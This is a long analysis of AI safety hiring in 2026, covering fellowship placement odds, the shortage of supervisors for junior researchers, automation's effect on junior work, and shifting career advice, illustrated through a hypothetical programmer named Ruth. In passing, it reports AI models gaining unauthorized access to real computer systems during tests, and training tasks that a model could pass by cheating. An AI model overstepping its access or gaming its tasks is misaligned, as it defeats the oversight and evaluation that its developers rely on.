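These numbers are hard to reconcile with the placement rates programs report. If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows went to work in AI safety, they would fill 1,600 posts, in a field that had about 1,100 staff in 2025. Part of the explanation is that many alumni counted as working in AI safety are doing independent research, a degree or another fellowship, none of which fills a post. Zurek's total may also be too high, and the field is probably larger than the 2025 list suggests. But the 80 percent figure is based on people who finished when the programs were much smaller. Zurek thinks the true share across all the fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 percent and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote ones. Unless hiring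 has grown very fast in 2026, Ruth's odds are probably worse than those alumni had.

### How many openings are for beginners

The evidence on seniority is thin. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that were open at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. The listings come directly from the employers' hiring systems, which avoids selection bias from job boards. Four jobs (6 percent) were clearly open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title had a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Eleven jobs stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. Anthropic's public job board, which mostly advertises work outside safety, had a similar share of early-career jobs.

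Four jobs is a very small sample, and 6 percent may be too low because the method relies on explicit signals, which about half of the jobs lacked. A "research engineer" job with no stated minimum, for example, might go to a strong MATS alumnus. If every job without a signal were open to newcomers, the share would be 54 percent.

A count on a single day also exaggerates the share of jobs that take a long time to fill. Suppose the eight organizations together advertise one senior job and one junior job every month, and each senior job stays open for six months and each junior job for one. On any day they will have six senior jobs and one junior job open, although they hire equal numbers of each.

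If 6 percent of the 524 research postings a year were open to beginners, there would be about 31 in the whole field. Anthropic alone has been hiring its fellows faster than that. Many of those fellows were not beginners, and the company had already watched them work for months, so their jobs may never have been advertised. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that unadvertised hiring makes early entry harder than the figures suggest, because much of it goes to senior people or through contacts. This is probably right for people outside the programs, but unadvertised hiring may make entry easier for those inside a lab residency.

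### Jobs that few programs train for

Employers can have too many applicants for research posts and too few for other work. Almost all the large fellowships train researchers, but about 57 percent of the postings on the 80,000 Hours board did not list research skills. Operations appeared in 15 to 19 percent of them (the board changed its categories in 2024), and management in 14 percent. Only 8.6 percent of the leadership posts listed research, while just over half listed management.

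Zurek thinks generalist posts are among the hardest to fill. Finance and legal staff can come from outside the field, but someone who runs a fellowship or advises donors needs to know the organizations and the arguments between them. The obvious way to learn this is through a fellowship, but fellowships select for research ability. Most student organizers of university AI safety groups, who would otherwise be natural candidates, study computer science and want to be researchers, partly because the pay is better.

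Zurek's own route was an exception. She had organized effective altruism groups and entered AI safety through Astra's six-month field-building track, which had places for two people in the first half of 2026. Constellation has since replaced that track with the Generator Residency, which it runs jointly with Kairos, a small organization that supports university groups. The new founding track at MATS also covers field-building. These programs are new and will not reduce the imbalance much for a while.

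Organizations can struggle to find suitable generalists even when many people apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven with people who run organizations or work on hiring. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Positions still stayed empty for months. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

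Employers and applicants explain this differently. Several hiring teams said that impressive resumes did not predict performance, and one found that people with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. Applicants thought that employers were screening for familiarity with the community, such as which events a person had attended, and could not judge experience from elsewhere. A reader of Zurek's review similarly objected to her claim that almost no pools of field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. Environmental groups, unions and religious movements have employed such people for decades, and the reader suggested that AI safety organizations might be looking in the wrong places. If the applicants are right, another fellowship for generalists would help people get past the screening without making them much better at the job.

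Grantmaking has the same shortage on a smaller scale, but with wider effects. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grantmakers say they leave promising projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them, so some research jobs are missing from the table because there are too few generalists. Advisers often describe grantmaking as something to do after years in a field, but a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that even junior people could help develop its technical strategy.

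Information security is the gap that fits Ruth best, since she can already program. Zurek found very few programs that train people for it, despite the demand from AI companies. Many ordinary employers teach information security, unlike knowledge of AI safety organizations, so Ruth could learn it in a job outside the field and move into AI safety later. Zurek adds that demand will depend on how much of the work AI systems take over, and she would like to see a good forecast.

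## Why employers take few junior researchers

Fewer fellows would be waiting for jobs if employers were willing to take on and train more beginners. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about this. He concluded that organizations could not absorb the many talented junior researchers entering the field, mainly because there were too few senior researchers to supervise them.

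### Too few supervisors

A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops. An organization with few senior researchers therefore has no time to train people, and it hires only those who can choose their own questions and work on them alone. Hiring mistakes also do harm, because a weak hire uses up supervision that a better one could have had. So hiring managers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on the recommendation of a colleague whose standards they know. They learn less from degrees, interviews and even publications, and almost nothing from ordinary academic references because, as Teichman heard, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

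Some invented numbers show how tight this limit can be. Suppose an organization has four senior researchers, each can supervise two juniors, and a junior needs close supervision for two years. It has eight places, and half of them come free each year, so it can take four new juniors a year. Money for twenty more junior salaries would not change that. If juniors could work alone after one year, it could take eight. (In 2019 Richard Ngo guessed that new graduates need between six months and two years to become a net benefit, so this range is not far-fetched.)

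Teichman describes his findings as impressions from interviews and does not count how many people said what. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it runs the kind of program that produces trusted references. Some larger organizations did not fit the pattern, because they clearly had the capacity to grow but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

### Better odds for fellows, but no more posts

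If employers want a trusted colleague's opinion of how someone works, a mentored fellowship is one of the few places where a newcomer can earn that reference. This makes a fellowship valuable to Ruth, but it doesn't give any employer another supervisor.

Imagine 100 people applying for ten junior posts. Twenty of them have done a fellowship, and employers give those twenty people eight of the posts. A fellow's chance is 40 percent, and everyone else's is 2.5 percent. Then the programs expand until 60 of the 100 have done a fellowship, and employers give them nine posts. A fellow's chance has fallen to 15 percent. The other 40 applicants still have 2.5 percent, so Ruth would still be six times as likely to get a post with a fellowship as without one, but the fellowship now adds 12.5 percentage points to her chances instead of 37.5. Employers have hired ten people in both cases. (All of these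 numbers are invented.)

The example assumes that employers fill every post. If an employer would otherwise leave a post empty because it trusts none of the applicants, a good reference can lead to an extra hire. Teichman's interviewees wanted better ways to tell candidates apart. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them look at four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Longer projects or four-week trials would help employers choose whom to hire, but wouldn't give them more time to supervise those people.

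Fellowships also take up the same senior researchers' time. MATS needed 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, even though it promises each fellow an hour a week, which is probably less attention than a junior employee would need. The programs could still increase the number of jobs in the long run if enough alumni become supervisors or start organizations.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

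MATS had asked employers similar questions before. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username) held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. They sorted researchers into three rough types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and let the results guide the next one.
- Connectors come up with new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
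- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the big AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Very small organizations also mainly wanted experienced Iterators. Organizations with ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Few employers wanted Connectors, since the founder of a small organization usually already filled that role.

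| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31, on technical work | 23, mostly on technical work, with some on governance |
| Most wanted for research | Iterators | Iterators |
| Amplifiers | Wanted most at organizations with 10–30 staff | Demand growing, especially in governance |
| Connectors | Little demand | Most technical organizations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
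| Beginners | Even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a lot to some teams | Employers choose people who need little supervision |
| Shortage of research leaders | Partly true, mostly at mid-sized organizations | A major limit on technical organizations |

The bottom row suggests that supervision became much scarcer in about eighteen months, but the change may be smaller than it looks. Supervision was already a problem in 2024, although it is more central in the later interviews. The 2024 project began as a check on the common claim that the field was short of research leaders, and yams and colleagues found this "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". But one of them wrote in the comments that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it weren't for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The same person estimated that one new manager makes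 room for five to ten more Iterators. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth.

Employers' expectations have changed more clearly. Their predictions about future needs differed in 2024, but by late 2025 most of the technical organizations thought AI would take over routine experiments and make people with new ideas more valuable. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that companies still wanted Iterators but increasingly looked for ones with exceptional research taste, meaning a good sense of which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

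MATS later put more weight on Amplifiers. Ryan Kidd, who helped edit both reports, told the podcast Into AI Safety about eighteen months after the first report that Amplifiers were the easiest gain to be made in building the field. That makes sense if each Amplifier lets an organization take several more junior researchers.

Both reports rely on existing employers, who are poor judges of what new organizations would need. One reader of the 2024 report said that asking employers how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

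### How AI companies fill engineering posts

At the big AI companies, safety work divides into research and implementation. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers then build the successful ones into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model less accurate or worse at coding. According to Teichman, nobody can learn this implementation work outside these companies, and it takes software skills that people usually develop over years in industry. The companies mostly fill the posts with engineers they already employ, who know their systems and standards. In 2024, yams and colleagues had already noted a related problem, that many developers risk being overwhelmed when they first meet a code base as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

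In early April 2026, Anthropic began reassigning its own staff to strengthen its defenses, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its older monitoring could not handle. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

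Anthropic published this account on August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. But the transfers came first and were not a response to those incidents.

The 150 engineers outnumber the roughly 127 technical posts that the whole field seems to add through growth each year. They already worked at Anthropic, which could not have recruited and trained that many outsiders in a few weeks, however good the fellowships were. But the transfers were temporary, so they did not fill 150 permanent posts that might otherwise have gone to fellows. Most of the work was also not closely related to alignment research. Anthropic has hired about 70 of its own fellows to work on safety, which fits Teichman's finding that outsiders have a better chance in research than in implementation.

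For Ruth, who programs well, an ordinary engineering job at an AI company might get her closer to some safety posts than a safety fellowship would, provided the company later let her move to safety work.

### What automation does to junior work

Some of the company teams Teichman interviewed said that in three years AI had "completely changed" how they worked. They were moving toward agents that build whole features unaided. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors, because they could tell when the code was badly designed and explain what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the tool produced, and someone later had to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for juniors who carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years, and thought judgment, work with other people and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more.

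AI agents could also make supervision scarcer for beginners. A senior researcher who once gave a well-defined experiment to a junior can now give it to an agent, and correcting the agent's work leaves less time for teaching. The junior would have learned from the experiment and might eventually have become a supervisor, but an employer with a deadline has little reason to consider that.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of the forecast. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports encouraging results from having the company's Claude model develop ways to correct alignment failures, but the failures were narrower than those in real products. Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training. Somebody still had to decide which failures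 to study, what to measure and how far to trust the scores, and those are the skills that Teichman's interviewees expected to become more valuable.

Anthropic's trouble with its training tasks that spring is perhaps better evidence, because it comes from everyday work. The company was creating new tasks faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious tasks, such as those a model could pass by cheating, but a person had to rule on each flag, so automation left people with more decisions to make. Flaws began to appear faster than staff could fix them. In April Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. We can't tell from this example how senior those reviewers needed to be.

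There is less evidence so far that employers have stopped wanting juniors. Only four of the 69 jobs in AIS Hiring Snapshot's June 2026 count were clearly for people early in their careers, but there is no earlier count to show whether that share has fallen. Anthropic has also greatly expanded its fellowship, which suggests it still has a use for people to run experiments. However, a four-month fellow is a much smaller commitment than an employee, and the interviewees' predictions were for the period between late 2027 and late 2030.

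AI has already made it harder to judge applications. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* collected seven interviews and a written reply from people who run AI safety organizations, and found that written applications no longer reliably show whether someone can think clearly. Recruiters interviewed later in 2026 described resumes that matched the job advertisement too closely to be believable. One had phoned applicants who could not talk about the experience they had listed. This gives employers another reason to prefer applicants who have worked with someone the employer trusts.

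### Is money the real limit?

Some people think employers are selective because they only have the money to pay a few people, not because supervision is scarce. In a LessWrong discussion about how hard the programs had become to enter, one participant argued that no kind of training could get juniors into senior jobs, because there are not many senior jobs either.

Lack of money appears to be one reason employers take few junior researchers. In the 2024 interviews, organizations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funds. A nonprofit that can't match an AI company's salaries will also struggle to hire senior researchers, and may then describe its problem as a lack of supervisors. Mentors endorsed the MATS fellows in the 2024 extension for several more months of research while MATS was paying, but few of the fellows who replied to the follow-up had found posts at established safety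 organizations. The mentors might have kept more of them if someone else had continued to pay.

But Anthropic's interpretability team expected a lack of managers to hold it back, and money can't easily explain that, because Anthropic is one of the best-funded companies in the field. Teichman also heard that supervision limits growth "even when funding exists". SERI, which ran the early MATS cohorts, paid its fellows itself and still found that mentor time was the limiting factor. Most likely, money is the tighter limit at very small organizations and supervision at larger ones.

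Watching how employers respond when one of the two shortages eases would give better evidence. If the wave of new funding that some people expected in 2026 reaches a group of nonprofits that had been limited by money, they should hire more juniors within a few months. If supervision was the limit, they would compete for senior people or leave some of the money unspent, and junior hiring would have to wait. A funder could also offer to pay any junior researcher's salary for two years at any organization willing to supervise them properly. If many organizations accepted, that would suggest the limit had been money rather than supervision, and if few did, the reverse.

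The opposite test is to follow organizations that hire a research manager without getting a larger grant. If they then take on five to ten more researchers, as one contributor to the 2024 report estimated, they must already have had the money. Neither set of MATS interviews includes such figures.

### Does experience elsewhere count?

If employers want people who can work alone, Ruth might do better to spend several years learning to do that elsewhere. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* offers some support for this. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications, who said they wanted people who could take responsibility for a piece of work and "hit the ground running". Since few people have five years of experience in AI safety, the managers said they would accept a strong record on similar work outside the field from someone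 who had thought seriously about AI risk.

BlueDot illustrates this with composite profiles of an engineer, a research lead, a communications lead and a policy lead. None of them is a beginner. Even the engineer has shipped good code in a demanding company and knows how to help a junior colleague who is stuck, so employers seem to want people who can supervise as well as do the work. BlueDot also says that a few impressive projects can make up for a lack of years, so Ruth may still have a chance. It says capable outsiders mostly lack context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. BlueDot says employers see the course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an obvious interest in promoting it.

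The 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had tried to enter AI safety after an average of fifteen years' work in fields such as technology, law, government and consulting. Thirteen of them called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. One had about fifteen years of senior experience with digital products, but met organizations that could not work out how to use it. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. Seven reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable.

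Employers were leaving posts open for months despite having hundreds of applicants, and some of the reasons lay with the employers. Three organizations admitted having trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Applicants complained that employers screened for familiarity with the community, and five people on the hiring side agreed, describing questions that were supposedly about values but tested this familiarity. A reader with more than twenty years in public health, most of them in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. BlueDot, however, describes its ideal policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government.

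Some outsiders do get in and do well. One organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. Within weeks, that person had learned enough about the field to have a very significant impact, according to a participant in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* A commenter doubted that weeks would be enough in most cases without a lot of individual mentoring. The panel announcement *AI Safety Needs Generalists* lists Joping Chai as people and operations manager at Apollo Research. Chai had earlier worked at BCG X, part of a consulting firm, at the online retailer Shopee and in Singapore's public service. 80,000 Hours used to recommend a similar career, with consulting first and AI safety later.

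The interviews probably make the barriers look worse than they are. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an article about hiring problems, and the interviewers did not separate those who had found a job from those who were still looking. Many wanted jobs in operations, communications or management, where employers often disagree about what they want in a candidate. Some employers also had good reason to be cautious because they had seen people with impressive resumes do badly in work trials.

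Outside experience seems to count most when an employer can test it or someone in the field can vouch for it. Engineering should therefore be one of the easier backgrounds to bring in, since a coding test or a public project shows much of what an engineer can do. An engineer with five years at a software company would probably have less trouble proving her skill than a public health official would. She would still need someone in AI safety who knew her work, and most software companies could not provide that contact.

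## What advisers have recommended since 2025

Some advisers are again steering newcomers toward doctorates and jobs outside the field, which might be reasonable if employers mostly want people who can already work alone. Their advice depends a good deal on whether the newcomer could get into a fellowship.

### What would count as a swing back

Advisers would have reversed their 2023 advice if they told people who could win a fellowship to take an outside job or start a doctorate instead. For example, an adviser might tell someone with an offer from MATS to decline it and spend three years at a software company. Suggesting the same job to someone MATS had rejected would be a much smaller change, because the adviser may still think the fellowship was the better choice. Alex Lawsen already thought in 2023 that people without a good offer were often better off in an engineering job than doing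 research alone.

The weaker change affects far more people, though. MATS turns down about 94 percent of its applicants, who then need another plan, at least at first. Ruth also has to make some of her plans before she knows whether MATS will accept her.

### Doctorates after fellowships

The nearest thing to a reversal was *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late-2024 post for people who had just finished MATS or a similar program and had no firm plans. Some were drifting into independent research, and others were applying for safety jobs in a very competitive market. The post argued that a doctorate is often better than independent research and recommended applying as a precaution, because anyone who missed that winter's deadlines could not start until September 2026.

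This doesn't meet the test, because these people had already done a fellowship. The doctorate was meant to replace what came after the fellowship, which for many was a grant or nothing.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* makes a more general case for doctorates. It argues that professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience, much like senior team leads in industry, and want their students to do well because others judge them by it. This argument looks stronger now that AI safety employers are short of supervisors, because universities have many supervisors outside the field. But the benefit depends heavily on the professor. One LessWrong commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate under someone whose research was not honest and of high quality.

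*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a warning from someone who quit a PhD on technical AI safety in Germany. Academics can't see which problems are urgent inside the AI companies, so they may spend years on a question that nobody there needs answered. They often lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that some safety research requires. Feedback is slow, and a student may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who knows little about the topic. The degree takes three to seven years. The post recommends trying for safety jobs and fellowships first, or taking an ordinary job somewhere a person will learn fast, such as an AI start-up.

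Yet the same post suggests a doctorate to people who have tried and failed to join a safety organization. This is partly because a new doctoral student may displace someone with no interest in AI safety, which adds a researcher to the field, whereas a new hire at a safety organization would displace another safety researcher.

That is a good argument, but it also applies to successful applicants. If Ruth turned down MATS, the next person on the mentor's list would take her place and probably do about as well. If she then did a doctorate on a safety problem, the field would have both of them. She would be wrong to decline the offer only if she was much better than the runner-up, or would learn much less at a university. Nobody has measured either difference, and advisers don't generally tell people with offers to think this way.

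One commenter on the post comes close, advising anyone who wants to do research to do a doctorate if they can get a place, because it is the easiest research funding to get for someone who has none. Students can still attend fellowships during the doctorate. The commenter was also promoting a doctoral training center at Lancaster University, but the point about funding is sound, since a doctoral stipend lasts for years, while a MATS fellow needs other income once the extension ends.

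Ruth can't easily fall back on a doctorate. 80,000 Hours thinks that getting into a top-twenty machine-learning program probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting those might take a year or two as a research assistant. Ruth has no publications, and a fellowship is one of the quicker ways to publish, so she might need one to get into a doctoral program.

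One of MATS's directors has written that he doesn't believe safety research requires a doctorate. He attributed the fierce competition for places to the field's small size and its shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers.

### A year or three elsewhere

80,000 Hours' main career review on technical safety has changed little since 2023. As of August 2026, it said the jobs were hard to get because of a shortage of managers. It still advised strong software engineers to apply right away and most other people to build skills first, usually in industry. It mentioned ARENA and MATS well down the page, among ways to get more experience for people who have another job, are doing a degree or need to learn more.

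This advice leans more towards preparing elsewhere than most of what advisers now publish, but 80,000 Hours was already giving it in 2023, so it can't be a recent reversal. It may not reflect a considered view of today's job market either, since the review still relies on a 2022 estimate of the field's size, which is about half the number of technical staff counted in 2025.

A hiring manager at Anthropic said the company would want to interview someone straight away if they could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Ruth could spend a month testing herself against this standard. If she met it, she would have a good reason to apply for jobs now, whether or not a fellowship accepted her.

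80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organizations wanted from applicants. When it came to building skills, they mentioned these programs most often, in this order:

1. BlueDot's courses
2. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European AI policy
3. MATS
4. GovAI's fellowships
5. ERA
6. Pivotal

One likely reason a short course comes ahead of MATS is that many of the leaders were hiring for jobs outside technical research. Several said that, except for technical research jobs, someone who is talented or has one to three years of experience in a relevant skill can learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get hired. For policy jobs, 80,000 Hours concluded that one to three years of general policy experience was plenty.

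The advice is to do both, first working in an ordinary job for a couple of years and then joining a short program. This takes far less preparation than a doctorate. The program is mainly for teaching AI safety to someone who is already useful. The exception covers exactly what Ruth, who wants to do research, wanted to know. 80,000 Hours also doesn't say how many of the 38 gave each answer, so "several" could mean four.

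The leaders recommended working at start-ups to learn operations and engineering and get used to working fast. They struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Three months of mentored research would give Ruth the knowledge of AI but none of the rest.

A later guide by an 80,000 Hours adviser is more optimistic about how quickly people can enter the field. The adviser, who has talked to hundreds of people about AI careers, thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. The adviser recommends starting with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, enough to hold a half-hour conversation at a conference and seem to understand the main problems, then trying small projects, talking to people in the field, and applying for fellowships and jobs.

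The guide's advice is more cautious than "three months" suggests. It proposes sending about a quarter of one's applications to dream jobs, half to the main target, and some or all of the rest to safer jobs outside AI safety that would build a particular skill for a year. If Ruth sent twenty applications, about five would go to places like Anthropic, ten to jobs and fellowships where she had a fair chance, and up to five to employers outside AI safety. The adviser also warns that side projects may not be enough for someone without relevant experience, who might first need a year in an outside job.

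The adviser says that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. Ruth can learn very little about her chances from this, because it leaves out everyone who followed the steps and didn't find work. An adviser with hundreds of past clients could try to count those people, and the count would be more useful than most of the tips.

### Starting without being accepted

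In November 2025 a newcomer to AI safety argued on LessWrong that people like them should largely stop applying for jobs and fellowships. The writer had begun moving into the field full-time that March and had spent about seven months concentrating on applications. The post said that the number of applicants was rising so fast that entry-level positions had become practically impossible for beginners to get, and that applying had mostly taught the writer how to look competent.

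The advice was for people who had been rejected several times, expected advanced AI soon and had enough money to live on. They should choose the risk they most wanted to reduce and pick one to three promising ways of reducing it. Then they should find out who was already working on those and offer them specific help for free. This is a way to enter the field directly, without a program or anyone's approval.

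The case for volunteering is that hiring is expensive, and an organization would often rather take on someone whose work it has already seen. That fits what employers told MATS. One volunteer took over an organization that runs a set of AI safety websites after doing competent work there, and another person who started as a volunteer now works at Redwood Research. Supporters of volunteering chose these examples, though, and there is no count of volunteers who got nothing from it.

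Many readers liked the advice but disagreed about who could afford to follow it. One reader didn't recommend it as a first job, because they thought most recent graduates would benefit from spending at least six months in a job with a boss, learning how to be a competent adult. Another suggestion in the same discussion was that anyone quitting a job should have at least three years' savings, two for doing the work and one for finding a way to earn money again.

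If Ruth's living costs are $3,000 a month (an invented figure), she would need $108,000 in savings to cover three years. She is unlikely to have that at 23, and the obvious way to get it is to work in software for a few years. So for anyone without family money, the advice to skip the programs can amount to advice to prepare elsewhere.

Other readers suggested keeping a paid job and spending four to eight hours a week on safety work. One had organized mentoring programs and led an AI Safety Camp project this way, but still thought it made sense to apply for safety jobs, since forty hours a week would be better than eight. Commenters told people with children, heavy student debt or no family support to put earning money first. Those people could save to fund their own safety work later, or give perhaps 10 percent of their income to support someone else's.

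One reader saw no point in saving up. If safety work now is worth much more than safety work in a few years, the reader argued, the money would do more good paying someone else to do it today. A grantmaker would also have judged that person worth funding, which nobody had yet done for the saver. This is a strong argument for people who only want to help the field, but it is less useful to those who also want a career in it.

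The advice suits some kinds of work better than others. A reader pointed out that it is hard to just start lobbying without contacts and credentials, and that someone who doesn't know what they are doing can cause harm. The writer replied that the work could be as harmless as offering to fix mistakes on an organization's website. That is true, but fixing a website is very different from a policy career.

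Another reader recommended emailing possible mentors directly because few people do so. By contrast, FIG, a mentoring program that was fairly open to beginners in 2023, now accepted fewer than 2 percent of applicants. Emailing mentors would work less well if everyone did it. If hundreds of rejected applicants wrote to the same hundred researchers, the researchers would have to screen them too, without an application form.

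Still, waiting for acceptance can leave a beginner stuck. One reader applied to a program that teaches machine learning. The program rejected them, citing their thin portfolio, and suggested adding safety projects. They couldn't do those projects without learning what the program taught.

### What happened to people who tried

*Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes combining a doctorate with a fellowship. In the autumn of 2025, during the fifth year of a doctorate at Brown University, Yong applied for jobs in AI safety and in multilingual language models. Most of the opportunities were outside safety because few of Yong's papers were about it. Yong turned down the offers, put off graduation until 2027 and joined the Astra fellowship. Interviews began in mid-May 2026, and Yong had attractive offers before mid-June.

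The fellowship changed the subject of Yong's work, but Yong already had years of research experience. The result is therefore better evidence of what Astra can do for a late-stage doctoral student than of what it could do for Ruth. Yong also took a risk that few people can take, rejecting job offers in order to become eligible for a different job, and would have had to find funding if the search had gone badly.

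*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* is by a fellow who started with no doctorate, no formal research experience and no first-author papers at leading conferences. The fellow advises against looking for jobs during the program, because a beginner gains more from impressing the mentor and earning a good reference. Yong did the opposite and began interviewing before the fellowship work had become a paper, partly out of worry that employers would run out of posts. Both choices make sense, because Yong already had a publication record, while the MATS fellow had little to show an employer until the project was finished. But a beginner who follows the MATS fellow's advice should save enough to cover several months of job hunting afterwards.

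Generalists have had a different problem, in that following advisers' suggestions has not always led to paid work in the field. Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, reports in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that she did nearly everything advisers suggest. She did unpaid work for two AI safety organizations, redesigning pages for one and rebuilding the other's website. She had two career advice calls, took a BlueDot course and went to a large effective altruism conference in London. After six months of treating her paid work as a side project, she had some promising leads in AI safety but no confirmed contract.

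Six months is twice as long as the three months in the 80,000 Hours adviser's guide, though it is not long for a change of career, and the leads may have turned into work since. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of generalists who know the field well, but one person who replied to Marais thought people should stop calling them scarce. The commenter argued that nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job if employers were desperate for generalists, and suggested saying "highly skilled generalists" instead, which is closer to what employers mean.

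Marais also questioned the common advice to publish one's thinking, which the 38 leaders had strongly endorsed. She could see why it would help someone in communications but doubted that it was a good use of an operations specialist's time. A hiring manager looking for generalists replied that he agreed. He thought applicants should clearly demonstrate success at the work they want to be paid for, and that this usually doesn't involve writing. Marais's evidence would be a website, and Ruth's would be code or an experiment.

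Another reply proposed that organizations offer outsiders short contracts, such as a few months' work improving the organization's hiring process. The outsider would get pay and a reference, and the employer could find out at little expense whether they were any good. This would give generalists some of the benefits researchers get from fellowships.

Some advisers now tell aspiring researchers to consider other jobs. One EA Forum post recommends considering research management, grantmaking, communications and similar work, on the grounds that far more people want to be researchers than there are research jobs. This advice changes which jobs newcomers should aim for, but says little about whether they should first prepare outside the field. The mix of job advertisements supports the advice, but Marais already had one of those other skills and still did not enter the field quickly.

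### "Make a plan this week"

The most urgent calls for direct entry came in the autumn of 2026, after several well-known forecasters had shortened their timelines. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that a six-year doctorate used to make sense because the field would still look much the same at the end, but that this is no longer a safe assumption. In October, according to its *Archive* (2026), 80,000 Hours told staff at AI companies to reassess their projects, and to move immediately if their current project was not their best chance to delay self-improving AI or stop it from going badly.

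In *It's still up to us in 2027*, on November 30, Rodriguez extended the call to people outside the field. She had previously been unsure how hard to push friends who asked whether to switch, especially if they were already saving lives in global health. Now she asked people who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She particularly addressed listeners who had spent years building career capital and had not yet used it.

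Her argument depends on a sum from Claire Zabel, who leads work at Coefficient Giving on what to do if little time remains. (Coefficient Giving is one of the main funders of 80,000 Hours, as Rodriguez discloses.) Suppose only one year is left in which people can affect the outcome, and switching takes three months. Someone who starts now has nine useful months, and someone who waits a month has eight. The month's delay costs

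1 / (12 − 3) ≈ 11 percent

of everything they could still do. With five years left, the same delay would cost 1 / (60 − 3), or a little under 2 percent.

If Ruth took the one-year figure literally, the usual fellowship route would also be too slow for her. ARENA, MATS and an extension would take well over a year, and only her work in the first twelve months would count. This reasoning favors people who can be useful within a few months, most of whom have already prepared somewhere. It is a good argument for an experienced operations manager to apply now, but a much weaker one for telling a beginner to start a long series of programs.

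Rodriguez warns that employers want people who understand the field and can direct their own work, and that her colleagues fairly often see people drop out once they realize how much effort the switch takes. She recommends taking a course such as BlueDot's, writing publicly and doing side projects. She says the attempt may fail but thinks the stakes justify it. Her advice may be good for the world even if most people who follow it gain nothing, but those people lose the time and effort they put in, and some will have left useful work to try.

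The newsletter writer thezvi took the shorter forecasts seriously but drew a different conclusion. In November, he accepted in *AI #194* that there was a real chance of passing a point of no return in 2027, but he thought people had changed their minds too much. He told readers to be ready both for 2027 to go crazy and for life to look mostly normal in 2029. Someone who quits a job with one year's savings would be unprepared for the second possibility.

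In August, the 80,000 Hours career review still put personal fit ahead of timelines in choosing a doctorate, adding that a student who learns there is less time than expected can drop out fairly easily. The two pieces of advice can therefore be compatible. A doctoral student might now leave for a job offer at a safety organization, but leaving without one would mean giving up a stipend and a supervisor to compete with many other applicants.

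Employers were also creating some new openings that autumn, though few were for beginners. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* said in September that the opportunities to get involved "have never been better". Coefficient Giving was offering founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization at scale. A new institute for mathematicians hoped to hire 10 to 30 people by January and reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. Thirty hires would noticeably enlarge a field this small. The newsletter had no good answer yet for people who were not founders, mathematicians or staff at AI companies, and suggested options such as writing to a representative or donating.

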